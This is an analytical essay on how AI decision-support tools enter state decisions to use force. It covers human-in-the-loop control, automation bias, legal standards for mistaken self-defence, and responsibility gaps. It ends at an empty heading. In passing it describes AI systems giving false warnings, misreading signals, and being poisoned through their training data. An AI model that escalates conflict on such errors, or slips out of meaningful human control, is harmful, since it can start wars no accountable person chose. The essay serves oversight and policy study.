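# Human authority over decisions of war and peace when states use AI decision tools

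## Where AI tools enter a decision to use force

A state resorts to force when it begins, widens or rejoins an armed conflict. In most countries political leaders make this choice, but they rely on others to collect intelligence, judge threats, draw up options and check the law. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does some of that work, mostly through decision-support systems, software that gives people analyses, predictions or recommendations but does not carry out the decision. A report from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists uses ranging from decisions about whom to attack, or whom to detain and for how long, to recommendations on military strategy.

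The US Department of Defense has wanted automated data processing in its command practice since at least the 1960s, and in the 1980s it began a decade-long programme to build AI that would help commanders make sense of a battle, according to E-International Relations (2022), an academic website. Early tools followed fixed rules. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed and always gives the same answer for the same input. Newer systems learn statistical patterns from large bodies of data, which lets them handle photographs and intercepted messages but also makes it hard to see how they get from input to output. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens the person using it, when it sometimes does the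 opposite.

### Starting a war and fighting one

*Jus ad bellum* is the law on whether a state may use force at all. Its core is the United Nations Charter, which forbids states to threaten or use force against one another, except in self-defence against an armed attack or when the Security Council authorises it. Once fighting has begun, international humanitarian law (*jus in bello*) governs how the parties conduct it, including which people and objects they may attack and how much harm to civilians they may risk. A missile strike that hits only a military target and harms no civilians can still start a war that is illegal under *jus ad bellum*.

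Most debate about military AI has concerned the conduct of war, especially autonomous weapons and software that recommends targets. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, want attention to shift from the battlefield to the war-room, and they distinguish two ways AI used there could lead a state into war.

One entry point is automated self-defence, in which a system detects signs of an attack and responds without waiting for a person. Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018), in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, thought this was likely in cyber defence, because attacks on networks move too fast for anyone to approve each response. Most of the defences they knew of only shielded the network, but a state could program one to strike back, and a damaging enough counter-attack would itself be a use of force. Deeks (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence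 and the Resort to Force*, repeats a land scenario from a *New York Times* blog in which an Estonian soldier on border patrol trips, his rifle goes off, and an armed Russian robot detects the shots. The robot could then respond without either government having decided that it should.

The other way is decision support, where the software informs people and they choose. According to Klaudia Klonowska's session report from the Asser Institute in The Hague, the technical difference is that a decision-making system can link to the physical means of carrying out a decision, such as a weapon.

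AI decision support is a more pressing concern than machines that decide to use force themselves. Erskine and Miller find very little inclination to let a machine decide on nuclear use. Decision support meets no such resistance, because a person still approves the decision. Intelligence agencies already use it, and a promise to keep humans in charge does not restrict it. Its dangers are less direct, as Blanchard and Bruun (2025) note in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*. A false identification by an autonomous weapon can kill at once, whereas a decision-support system does harm only if people act on its error. That extra step is a safeguard if the people involved check the system's output.

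### From raw data to an order

Suppose a government notices a neighbour moving missile launchers towards the border. It first needs to collect more information. Martin's *AI and expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal, describes intelligence as leaders delegating their senses. Leaders cannot sit in on another country's deliberations, so case officers recruit people with access, satellites photograph the missiles, and agencies intercept communications. At this stage, AI mostly sorts and translates. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) classes spotting vehicles in an image as low-level analysis, which junior staff would otherwise do.

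Trained analysts normally then combine the sources, a step intelligence services call fusion, and judge whether the photographs, radio traffic and agent's report describe an exercise or preparations for an attack. Software can search all the material at once for patterns in movements or communications that no individual would have time to find. It can also connect unrelated items by mistake, and later readers see only the combined picture.

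In threat assessment, senior analysts and intelligence chiefs usually judge how likely an attack is and how soon it might come. Erskine and Miller cite reports that the consultancy Rhombus Power, and contractors working with US special forces, have tested machine-learning systems for predicting an adversary's attacks. Deeks and colleagues write that such a system might also estimate the damage a state would suffer if it waited and was attacked, the damage it would cause by striking when no attack was coming, and the damage the enemy would do in reply to a strike.

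Invented numbers show how much the decision then depends on the forecast. Suppose the three amounts are 100, 40 and 20, and *p* is the probability of an attack. The expected loss is 100*p* from waiting and 20 + 40(1 − *p*) from striking first. Striking has the smaller expected loss once *p* passes roughly 0.43, so a forecast of 50 percent favours war and a forecast of 40 percent favours waiting. The legal test is whether force is necessary, not whether it brings the smaller loss, but a worried cabinet might reason this way. Forecasts of war are hardly reliable enough for that. Müller and colleagues point out that there are few past decisions to go to war for a system to learn from, that each typically concerns a new enemy, and that nobody can find out afterwards what would have happened otherwise.

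Analysts then write the report. In April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, disclosed that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). No human took part in writing it, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). Ellis expected AI "co-workers" in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* lists drafting assessments, verifying findings and spotting trends among their planned tasks. Ellis said the assistants would not do the analysts' thinking, but analysts do some of that thinking as they draft, when they decide whether to write "may" or "probably", what to put in the first paragraph and which doubts to leave to an annex.

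Planners and senior officials use the report to write options, such as a protest, a mobilisation, a blockade or a strike. AI can now process a broad range of data and generate scenarios with recommended courses of action, and Scale AI has promoted a version of Meta's Llama model for planning military operations. The philosopher Karina Vold, whose work Erskine and Miller summarise, sees a benefit for tired commanders because software can narrow and rank a long list of options. But it is much harder for a leader to choose an option that was dropped before the meeting than to reject one that is still on the list.

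Government lawyers have to say whether each option is lawful. They must judge whether an armed attack has occurred or is imminent, who is behind it, and whether force is necessary and the response would be proportionate. Software can help with the facts, for instance by estimating who launched a cyber attack. Deciding what the facts amount to in law is harder, because lawyers themselves disagree. Some allow a state to act before it is attacked only where the need is "instant, overwhelming", a phrase from 1842. Others, as Deeks and colleagues report, accept action in the last feasible window before an attack. A single answer from software would hide that disagreement. Erskine (2025), in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, the policy report of an Australian research project, calls this the risk of "predicted permissibility", in which unwarranted certainty makes starting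 a war look more permissible than it is.

Civilian leaders usually make the decision to use force, after advice from soldiers, intelligence officials and lawyers and, in some countries, a vote in parliament. AI has no formal part in the decision, but most of what a leader knows about the situation may still come from AI systems, and their accounts may conflict. The US intelligence community has 18 organisations, and Erskine and Miller think rival agencies will probably build their own systems and send leaders competing assessments.

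Staff officers turn the decision into orders, some of which they have prepared in advance. In US Army doctrine, "decision points" are moments when planners expect the commander to face a key choice. For each one, the staff list courses of action and the conditions that trigger them in what is essentially a spreadsheet. Software that tracks whether events meet those conditions would influence when the commander has to choose among the options the staff have already set.

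### Ultimatums, recognition and terms of peace

Diplomatic decisions draw on the same chain of work, and some are close to decisions for war. An ultimatum is a threat with a deadline, and the UN Charter covers threats of force as well as its use. Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to accept its ultimatum in July 1914 and declared war within days. Recognising a territory can also help a state justify war. Russia recognised two breakaway regions of Ukraine on 21 February 2022 and invaded three days later, claiming to defend them. Ceasefire terms and treaty offers depend on forecasts of what the other side will accept and how long it can hold out, and analysts now use software to help make such forecasts.

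There is little research on AI in these choices, and the nearest work concerns nuclear crises. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, in a brief for Erskine's report, argue that AI could help leaders recognise that an adversary may be acting out of fear, and that their own moves may have caused it. They also warn that relying too much on data could crowd out the face-to-face contact that trust depends on. Their evidence is theory and thought experiments about past crises such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, so it shows only that these effects are possible.

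### A process with a signature at the end

E-International Relations treats a decision as the output of a process and compares it to a recipe, where replacing nutmeg with chilli powder produces a different dish. By the time a person approves a strike, earlier steps have already framed the question. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* describes how US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in spring 2026 over a false report produced with a chatbot's help, even though people were formally in charge. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, takes the episode as a sign that having a human at the end of the process offers little reassurance when the input is wrong.

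If everyone who worked on the analysis is considered to have shared in the decision to use force, a leader can claim that others made it. The final approval still matters legally and politically, even when earlier work did most to shape the decision.

The usual terms for human involvement describe the final decision to use force better than the process leading to it. With a human *in* the loop, no action follows unless a person takes or approves it, as when a president reads an AI-written assessment and decides whether to order a strike. A human *on* the loop supervises a system that acts unless someone stops it, like an officer who watches an air-defence battery fire automatically and can stop it. With the human *out* of the loop, the system acts alone, as when a cyber-defence program counterattacks before anyone has seen the alarm. A person in the loop has meaningful control only if they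 have the time, information and power to reject the machine's proposal.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can leave a person in the role who no longer exercises judgement. A duty officer might pass a missile alarm up the chain of command because the computer raised it. Stanislav Petrov, on duty in a Soviet bunker in 1983, refused to do so because he reasoned that a real American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, according to Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, describe the bias as deference replacing judgement. They expect it to weaken commanders' ability to judge as well, since commanders develop that ability by practising it.

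Opacity means that users, and often developers, cannot see why a system produced an output. For example, the estimated chance of an invasion might jump overnight from 30 to 70 percent without anyone being able to tell which reports caused the change. Deeks and colleagues worry that a state could then be unable to explain why it used force, even if it wanted to. They also acknowledge that an algorithm that came with explanations for its recommendations might leave a state better able to give its reasons than it is now.

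### Three demands

Human authority requires that accountable people decide whether to start, widen or end hostilities. It is meant to prevent a war that no accountable person chose, either because a machine acted or because leaders treated its output as final. In Erskine's report, the sociologist Jenny Davis calls for a ban on automating decisions to resort to force. She wants experts in war and intelligence involved in these decisions, since purely technical staff could not weigh the consequences. Erskine, in her own brief, asks governments to say explicitly that leaders remain fully responsible when software advises them.

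Engineers make a tool modular by building it from separate stages with defined inputs and outputs, so that people can test, replace or switch off each one. Without modularity, an error in reading a photograph can carry through to the list of options with no point at which anyone would catch it, and a government that stops trusting one part has to give up the whole tool. Müller and colleagues recommend parts of this approach: a checking system independent of the language model, several separate human verifications before an attack, and a central way to shut the model down.

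Transparency requires that the user can see which program or person produced each stage of an analysis. This should stop a minister from mistaking a machine's guess for an analyst's judgement, or from counting one source twice because two programs restated it. A provenance record is a log attached to a piece of analysis that shows its sources and who or what carried out each step. In a report, Erskine asks governments to document the roles of systems and people and to make sure they can see contractors' training data. Müller and colleagues want logs of everything that goes into a model and comes out. But Erskine and Davis concede that some points inside a machine-learning system cannot be audited at all, so even with such a record, a leader could know which model made a forecast, and from which reports, without knowing why the figure was 70 percent rather than 30.

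## Arguments for leaving decisions of war and peace to people

A leader who cannot find out why a model put the chance of invasion at 70 percent has one reason not to let the model decide. Other reasons would hold even if the forecast were accurate and fully explained.

### Weighing lives

The argument from moral agency starts from the fact that deciding to go to war means deciding to kill people, many of whom have done nothing to deserve it. Whoever makes that decision must be able to weigh the deaths against the reasons for fighting, and must answer for the result. This requires a moral agent, someone who can deliberate, examine their own reasons and act differently because of what they find. Today's AI systems are not moral agents, so the decision has to stay with people.

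States are not human either, yet people blame Russia, and not only Vladimir Putin, for invading Ukraine. If an organisation can be a moral agent, then being human cannot be a requirement. Defenders of the argument reply that a state can reconsider its aims, as when a cabinet decides that a war it has planned would be wrong and calls it off. A forecasting model ranks strikes by whatever measure its developers chose. A language model will produce criticisms of that measure if asked, but it has no authority to abandon the measure.

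Erskine and Miller go further, arguing that AI systems cannot think at all and that language models do not seek truth. The models predict which symbol is likely to come next, so their output is always made up, even when it happens to match reality. Erskine and Miller fear that leaders who mistake fluent output for reasoned judgement will defer to it even more readily than people already defer to computers.

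The fear is reasonable, but the claim behind it is hard to maintain in late 2026. Next-symbol prediction is how developers begin training a language model. They then train it on problems with checkable answers and reward the correct ones. Models trained this way now solve hard problems in mathematics and programming, where a proof or a test can confirm the answer. "Making things up" does not explain why they succeed so often.

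For a cabinet, being able to check an AI model's answer matters more than the philosophical question of whether the model was thinking. A mathematician can check a proof line by line, but nobody can repeat the week before an invasion to see whether a threat would have stopped it.

The moral argument does not depend on Erskine and Miller's claim. Even if a model reasoned better than any minister, it would have nothing to lose by being wrong, because voters could not remove it, no court could try it, and it would have no relatives at the front. But this is an argument only against handing over the decision, since a minister who reads a model's forecast and then decides is still a moral agent.

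### Reasons that others can judge

Governments have to justify their wars. Article 51 of the UN Charter requires a state that uses force in self-defence to report it to the Security Council immediately, and citizens expect to hear why their army is fighting. Erskine and Miller base an argument about legitimacy on this expectation. A leader can justify a war only with reasons they understand and can defend. Opaque software supplies a conclusion without the reasons, so a state that relies on it may not fully understand its own decision. If the process also relies on outside companies and their systems, people may doubt that the state was in control.

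When leaders give specific reasons for going to war, others can check them, even if the reasons are bad. In 2003 the American and British governments justified invading Iraq chiefly by claiming that it had weapons of mass destruction. The claim was false, but it was specific enough for inspectors to search for the weapons and report that they were not there. Inspectors would have nothing to search for if a government's whole case were that a model had rated the threat at 70 percent.

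Wars between states are too rare for any forecasting system to have built up a long record of correct forecasts. A supporter of these tools might point out that people constantly rely on instruments they do not understand. Few ministers could explain how radar works, but they trust it because engineers have tested it against aircraft whose positions they already knew. A long record of correct forecasts would likewise be a reason to trust a forecasting system, and a leader could give that reason in parliament.

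Leaders may also follow the machine's advice and have their speechwriters find respectable reasons afterwards. The public would then hear a clear justification that played no part in the decision. Publishing how the software works might not help. Bianca Baggiarini thinks the demand for algorithmic transparency is misguided, because deciding with algorithms is inherently opaque: it is anonymous and breaks decisions into fragments. She expects AI-enabled decisions on the use of force to undermine democratic legitimacy. Her argument is a good reason not to expect much from published code, but a weaker objection to making a minister say which facts made force necessary and defend them under questioning.

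### Fear and warning shots

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening a response. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought nuclear weapons made this easy, since any leader can work out what a nuclear exchange would do to their own country and will act cautiously. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, asks how using AI in nuclear decisions affects this reasoning. Waltz's kind of deterrence needs leaders who are afraid and who assume their opponents are afraid too. Each side reads the other's moves as the choices of people who hesitate, bluff and look for a way out. If software makes or hurries those choices, the assumption no longer holds, and rivals may misread each other. On this argument, people should make these choices themselves.

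Erskine and Miller cite a scenario by Deeks in which autonomous underwater vehicles escalate a clash into war, partly because one of them cannot recognise a warning shot. A human captain would understand the shot as a signal to turn back. Zatsepina has a similar concern, and worries less about malfunctions than about systems that work as intended but misinterpret an adversary. Russia's concept of "strategic deterrence" covers military and non-military pressure in peacetime and war, so a system built on Western assumptions could mistake a Russian show of force for preparations to attack. Her analysis is conceptual, and she makes no claim about how Russia uses AI in nuclear decisions.

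But fear does not always restrain people. A leader who expects an enemy's first strike to destroy their missiles has a reason to fire them early. People also misread signals, which AI can now forge. The Irregular Warfare Center, a US defence research centre, reports that during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert spread on social media. Leaving the decision to people would not have protected either government from that recording.

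Automation could strengthen deterrence by making retaliation more certain. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes Perimeter, a Soviet Cold War system, though experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no reply from the General Staff, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the launch order. An enemy could then not escape retaliation by killing the leadership, but a false alarm and a failed communications line together might have been enough to start a nuclear war.

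The same article links the danger to how secure governments feel. States confident that they could retaliate after a first strike have little reason to take risks with AI, while those that fear losing their missiles may automate to save time. AI can add to that fear by making mobile launchers and submarines easier to track. There is hardly any evidence yet on how militaries will use AI in nuclear systems. The deterrence argument is therefore a good reason not to automate a response, but a much weaker reason to keep AI out of analysis that a cautious, frightened person will read.

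### The human record

These arguments are about who should decide, so someone who mainly wants fewer wars may find them irrelevant. Human leaders have a terrible record, as Renic (2026) concedes in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, which opposes relying on AI in these decisions. Leaders have always overestimated their chances of victory and underestimated the cost, and they have fought out of revenge, fear and frustration. Experts also underestimate a side's chances, as in February 2022, when many in Russia and the West expected Ukraine to fall quickly.

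If Putin had received a sound estimate of Ukrainian resistance, and believed it, he might not have invaded. A good decision tool could avert a war by providing such an estimate, or by showing that a neighbour suspected of preparing an attack was only conducting an exercise. Anyone who wants to keep such tools out of decisions about war has to consider the wars they might have prevented.

So far there is little evidence that AI tools can predict wars. Rhombus Power says that it anticipated the invasion of Ukraine four months ahead, but it is hard to judge that success without knowing how many invasions it predicted that never happened. A system that US special forces tried in Afghanistan reportedly predicted insurgent attacks with 70 percent accuracy, but insurgents attacked often enough for software to learn their habits, and states start wars far less often. A ruler whose officials are afraid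 to bring bad news may not get it from software either, because the same officials choose the data and the questions.

### The tragic sensibility

Renic's case against the tools begins with two tests from the just war tradition, which concerns when war is morally permissible. A state should not start a war that it has no reasonable prospect of winning, since the deaths would serve no purpose. It also should not use limited force, such as a drone strike or a temporary no-fly zone, if this will probably escalate into open war. Both tests require predictions, so they look well suited to software, which Renic thinks makes it especially tempting to use. Renic argues that good judgement about war needs a "tragic sensibility", an acceptance that foresight is limited, uncertainty is permanent and unchecked ambition is dangerous. Leaders may lose this sensibility when software gives them a percentage.

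Success in war has no common measure. For Ukraine it could mean retaking Crimea, recovering the land lost since 2022, or surviving as an independent country. Someone has to choose among these goals before a model can estimate the odds, and that choice is political. In Vietnam, American officials measured progress by counting enemy dead and underestimated how long the North Vietnamese would keep fighting. In Libya in 2011, NATO's military victory was never in doubt. Renic thinks a decision tool would surely have predicted it, but it would have given governments no useful information about the collapse that followed. Renic also fears action bias, an irrational preference for doing something over doing nothing. Goalkeepers show it when they dive at penalties instead of standing still, and software that keeps proposing actions could encourage it in a cabinet.

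Yet American officials in Vietnam and NATO governments in Libya made these mistakes without AI. The examples show that narrow, numerical thinking about war is dangerous. Whether software makes it worse depends partly on what people ask it to do. A planning staff could ask a model to list the ways a victorious intervention might ruin a country, which people in a hurry tend to skip.

Erskine and Miller set Vold's more hopeful case against Renic's. Vold argues that commanders under pressure rely heavily on intuition, which lets experts quickly see what is important in a complicated situation but also misleads them. Besides cutting down the list of options, software could draw diagrams showing how terrain, forces and supply routes depend on one another, so that a commander understands the situation better when advising the cabinet. A wearable device could also detect exhaustion and prompt an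 adviser to rest before recommending a war. The advisers who met in the White House Situation Room on 12 September 2001 had hardly slept, and tired people are often poor judges of how tired they are. Vold presents these as possible benefits and does not recommend deploying such tools.

Renic and Vold could both be right, because a tool might help a commander now but weaken their judgement over ten years. To find out, researchers could run experienced officers and officials through a series of realistic crises, giving only some teams a decision tool and making it wrong in a few cases. Judges who did not know which teams had the tool would read the transcripts. They would check whether teams asked the questions Renic cares about, such as what victory would mean, what would come after it and whether to do nothing. They would also check whether the tool helped teams notice important facts and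 choose better when tired, as Vold expects.

The researchers would take the tool away after a year of regular use. If its users then asked fewer of those questions than people who had never had it, that would be strong evidence for Renic's view. If they asked just as many, and had made better decisions with the tool, particularly late at night, Vold's case would be much stronger. A one-afternoon experiment could not settle this, because Renic's main claim is about how people's character and habits develop.

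### Whether a state can still learn

States can also lose good habits. Erskine and Miller summarise an argument by Erskine and Davis that a state learns as an organisation when it examines what it did and then changes its rules, procedures or culture. The change can outlast the officials who made it. For example, Britain's inquiry into the 2003 Iraq war, chaired by Sir John Chilcot, reported in 2016 that the government had joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options. Officials then reviewed how Britain makes national security decisions.

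Erskine and Davis expect AI to weaken this ability as it spreads through a government's routines. Information from new tools may bypass existing committees and chains of command, and the reviews those bodies used to carry out may lapse. Investigators may be unable to trace a decision further back than a model's output. Officials may come to see checks on the software as redundant and shorten them, which builds automation bias into a ministry's procedures regardless of what individual staff think. Because models learn from past data, they favour what states have done before and are less likely to suggest a new course of action.

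When other governments condemn a war, their criticism will improve a state's later conduct only if the state has the same ability to work out what went wrong and reform itself. Erskine and Davis say that outside pressure cannot restrain a state without this ability, but they do not say that the ability guarantees restraint. A government can examine its conduct carefully and still decide to carry on.

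Nobody has yet shown this decline in a real government. The Chilcot inquiry took seven years to investigate a decision made without AI, and it had to rely partly on the memories of people with reputations to protect. Software could make the next inquiry easier in one respect. If a government kept the exact version of a model and all its inputs, investigators could run it again without one intelligence report and see whether the forecast changed, which they cannot do with a prime minister. A government that kept no such records would be in the position Erskine and Davis fear.

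### When a veto is only formal

These arguments assume that a person really decides, but a government can keep a human in the loop who does little more than sign. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) proposes extending meaningful human control, a standard from the debate on autonomous weapons, to decision-support systems. The people who decide would need to be able to assess whether what the system has detected is real, form a considered view of its recommendations, estimate what would happen if they followed the advice, and filter it. Without these abilities, they cannot serve as a fail-safe that catches the machine's errors before they do harm.

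A nuclear missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact, and advocates of using AI in early warning hope that faster processing of sensor data will leave leaders more of that time to think. Amoroso and colleagues reply that checking the AI's output also takes time. Suppose present methods take ten minutes to identify a launch and AI takes one. If staff then spend twelve minutes verifying the AI's finding, a leader with 30 minutes has 17 left to decide, instead of the 20 that present methods would leave.

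Staff cannot safely skip checking an attack warning, because even a very accurate system can raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a system catches 99 percent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, about 99 of every 100 alarms will be false. If a crisis raises the chance to one in a thousand, about 91 of every 100 will be real. The warning looks the same in both cases, so interpreting it requires a political judgement about how likely an attack was beforehand. Petrov also drew on knowledge that the sensors could not provide when he dismissed the alarm in 1983.

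AI systems also make errors that a person looking at the same image would avoid. Developers would have to train an early-warning model largely on simulated attacks because there have been hardly any real ones. The opacity of these systems could make each alarm slower to investigate, though Amoroso and colleagues do not measure how long verification takes. A separate radar that quickly confirmed or contradicted a satellite's alarm could leave the leader better off. If a state fired back at an attack that was not happening, lawyers would disagree about whether an honest mistake excused the state.

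Superiors can create time pressure themselves. Amoroso and colleagues cite press reports that Israeli personnel spent about 20 seconds on each target that an AI system had marked in Gaza, under pressure to keep up with the software. Staff who prepare a cabinet's options could face similar pressure if they believe a rival is moving at machine speed. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* warns that overwhelmed operators may in effect cede their judgement to the computer. Such operators would formally remain in the loop but would only be watching.

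People can also reject a correct warning. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes a cycle in which users first trust a new technology too much and later, once it has improved, too little. A leader with a genuine veto could dismiss accurate evidence that an apparent attack was only an exercise, and start a war that the software might have prevented. The aim is for users' trust to match the system's reliability, which they cannot judge without time and a record of its past errors.

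Amoroso and colleagues want designers to slow the process down at high-stakes decisions, and they want users trained to question the system as well as operate it. Renic similarly asks governments to leave people time to deliberate when events do not fit the software's assumptions. There is little time when missiles may already be in the air, but most governments take days or weeks to decide whether to start a war, and they could reserve some of that time for challenging the analysis.

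People may not use a veto even when they have time to. Amoroso and colleagues point out that someone who overrides the software and turns out to be wrong can expect personal blame, while someone who follows a bad recommendation can blame the AI. A careful officer who doubts an alarm may therefore still pass it on.

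## Who is responsible when an AI tool shaped the decision

Suppose the alarm that the officer doubted was false, but the government struck first and several thousand people died. The victims' families, the attacked state and the government's own citizens all want to know who is responsible. If a machine-influenced decision leads to harm and they cannot fairly hold anyone responsible, there is a responsibility gap.

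### How a gap could open

The software is not a moral agent, though people may blame it. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, explains that most lawyers also refuse to treat it as a defendant, because it cannot have the guilty state of mind that a crime requires. Erskine and Miller worry that leaders will still shift responsibility to it. A system that appears to deliberate also appears able to take responsibility for its advice, so a leader may feel "off the moral hook".

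Many people contributed to the false alarm. A company gathered the training data, engineers built the model, officials bought and tested it, integrators connected it to the ministry's networks, and analysts passed its output to the cabinet. Lawyers and philosophers call this the problem of many hands. If each of these five groups makes a serious error in one case out of 20, independently of the others, about 23 percent of the assessments that reach the cabinet will contain at least one serious error, although each group can truthfully say that it avoids such errors in 95 percent of cases.

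Blame also normally depends on what a person could foresee and control. The engineers did not know that a neighbour would hold an exercise that resembled an attack, and the minister could not see why the model raised the alarm. If nobody foresaw the error or could have stopped it, each of them seems to have an excuse.

Andreas Matthias made this argument about learning machines in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied it to autonomous weapons in 2007. Philosophers have since proposed many ways to close the gap, and *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2022) sorts and compares them.

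The argument takes too narrow a view of what people must foresee to be responsible. A hospital that lets an untrained surgeon operate is at fault even if nobody could have predicted which artery the surgeon would cut. Officials who put an untested forecasting tool into a missile-warning system are likewise at fault, though they did not foresee this particular alarm. But if the government never said whose job the testing was, each group can claim it was someone else's. Much of the gap in responsibility is therefore a failure to assign duties beforehand.

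Even if everyone had clear duties and carried them out, some errors would still be no one's fault. A tool can pass every reasonable test and still be wrong when it is used for a real decision. Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, accepts that a person or an institution may be responsible for such an error without anyone deserving blame. The same happens without AI, when a careful analyst makes an honest mistake. AI makes it harder to assign responsibility if it adds contributors whom parliament cannot question, such as foreign companies, or if its opacity makes it harder to show what a careful person would have noticed.

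### What each claim has to prove

A person can be morally accused of causing harm only if they were at fault. Devitt, in a chapter on civilian harm caused by human-AI teams, says that the person's action must have been a significant cause of the harm and must have been faulty, which includes recklessness (foreseeing harm and doing nothing) and negligence (not considering harm that was probable). The person must also have understood the situation, been able to intervene and been free to decide. Ignorance does not excuse people who kept themselves ignorant, such as a minister who told staff not to bring the test results.

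Political responsibility requires much less. An opponent in parliament has to show that the minister held the office and that the matter fell within it, and the usual penalty is losing the job. Lord Carrington resigned as British foreign secretary in April 1982, days after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, because his department had not foreseen the invasion. An official review later found that the government was not to blame for the invasion. Carrington had taken responsibility without being at fault. A minister whose department relied on a faulty forecast could do the same.

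To hold another state responsible, an injured state must show that the conduct was the other state's and that it broke an international obligation. It does not have to identify the programmer or the officer. A state's armed forces are part of the state, so the difficulty of dividing responsibility among many people largely disappears. It remains uncertain whether an honest mistake breaks the rules on the use of force.

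Criminal responsibility is the hardest kind to establish, because prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt what a specific person did and what that person knew or intended.

### When a machine's mistake starts a war

The UN Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". On a strict reading, a state that responds to an attack that never happened has broken the law, however careful it was. Several governments have resisted that reading. In 1988 the crew of a US warship mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The United States suggested that such a factual mistake might not make it legally responsible. Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Argentina and Brazil seemed to agree.

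Deeks tentatively concludes that a state must act in good faith and in an objectively reasonable way. A government that made an honest mistake after taking proper care might meet this standard, but a negligent or reckless one would not. She tests the standard on three hypothetical cases involving armed underwater vehicles that fire without waiting for human approval.

In the first case, two of State B's warships sail peacefully through State A's territorial sea, as the law allows. A flaw in A's vehicles causes them to mistake this for an imminent attack and sink the ships. A has plainly broken the law if the standard is strict. Under the reasonableness standard, whether A broke the law depends on how well it trained and tested the system, and Deeks would make A prove that it took enough care. Even if A proved this, it might have to pay for the damage, though lawyers dispute that. Deeks presumes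 that the result would be the same if an AI system had advised a person to fire.

In the second case, State B secretly poisons the data used to train A's vehicles. The vehicles mistake a cruise ship from State C, with 1,000 passengers, for a warship about to attack, and fire on it and on a naval centre in C's territory. If the poisoning came before A's tests, A is probably responsible, since reasonable security and testing should have exposed it. If B hacked the system after the tests, A has a better defence. It could plead *force majeure*, an unforeseen event beyond its control, although critics would reply that A accepted this risk when it deployed the vehicles.

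Few lawyers would call poisoning the data a use of force in itself. The case against B is stronger if B could foresee that the vehicles might fire missiles as a result. C has to decide whether to strike back. If it believes A's explanation, it has no need to use force, so A should contact C immediately and perhaps show it the technical evidence. A would then have to reveal details of a secret weapon to a country it had just attacked, and if A had kept poor records, it would have little evidence to show.

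The third case, which Erskine and Miller cite, is the clash over a warning shot. State A's underwater vehicles approach State B's and inspect them with sonar. B's vehicles jam the sonar, and A's treat the jamming as hostile and fire warning shots. B's treat the shots as an attack and sink A's vehicles. Each system does what its makers trained it to do. Deeks thinks that in 2015 both states might have pleaded *force majeure*, because such encounters were so rare. Because many states now use underwater vehicles, she thinks both states acted unreasonably in failing to expect one.

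She would require extra checks before a state deploys such a system. The system would have to perform at a very high level of confidence, withstand attacks by friendly hackers, and face a rival system in tests. If governments think reasonableness does not require this much, she suggests a stricter standard, an "abundance of caution". She expects these checks would very likely have prevented all three accidents. That seems optimistic for the third, because testers building a mock opponent do not know how a real rival has trained its vehicles.

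Little state practice supports any of these standards, as Deeks herself says. Marko Milanovic, who has studied mistaken self-defence closely, would excuse an honest and reasonable mistake made while reacting with no time to deliberate. A cabinet that spent two weeks considering a forecast of invasion could hardly rely on that excuse, because it had time to look for a second source and ask how often the tool had been wrong.

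### Why a criminal trial is unlikely

Aggression is the crime of starting or waging a seriously unlawful war. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), limits the crime to people who can control or direct a state's political or military action, as the Nuremberg Academy explains, and to acts that are manifest violations of the UN Charter. A president has that kind of power, but an engineer who hid bad test results does not. The court's rules also require that the accused was aware of the facts that made the use of force unlawful, and a president who sincerely believed a false alarm was not aware that there was no attack.

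So the person who knew about the fault may be too junior to commit the crime of aggression, and the leaders who could commit it may not have known. Better software would not close this gap, because it comes from the definition of the crime. Leaders who had reason to distrust the tool have a weaker defence. Coco reports that some lawyers would hold people criminally responsible for results they knew would follow in the ordinary course of events, for example if they used a system in conditions where it predictably fails. Coco writes about war crimes and other atrocities, and a court might not reason in the same way about aggression.

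In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) oppose strict liability, under which a prosecutor would not have to prove any guilty state of mind. They want judges to adapt two existing doctrines to decision-support systems. Command responsibility covers superiors who fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, and accessory liability covers people who help others commit crimes. Adapting them could bring more people to trial for unlawful attacks during a war, but it would do little to extend liability for the decision to start one, because the charge of aggression would still apply only to leaders.

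The ICC cannot prosecute many of those leaders for aggression. According to the Coalition for the ICC's *What is the crime of aggression?*, the court has no jurisdiction over aggression involving states that have not joined it unless the Security Council refers the case. The United States, Russia and China have not joined, and each can veto a referral.

### Taking responsibility in advance

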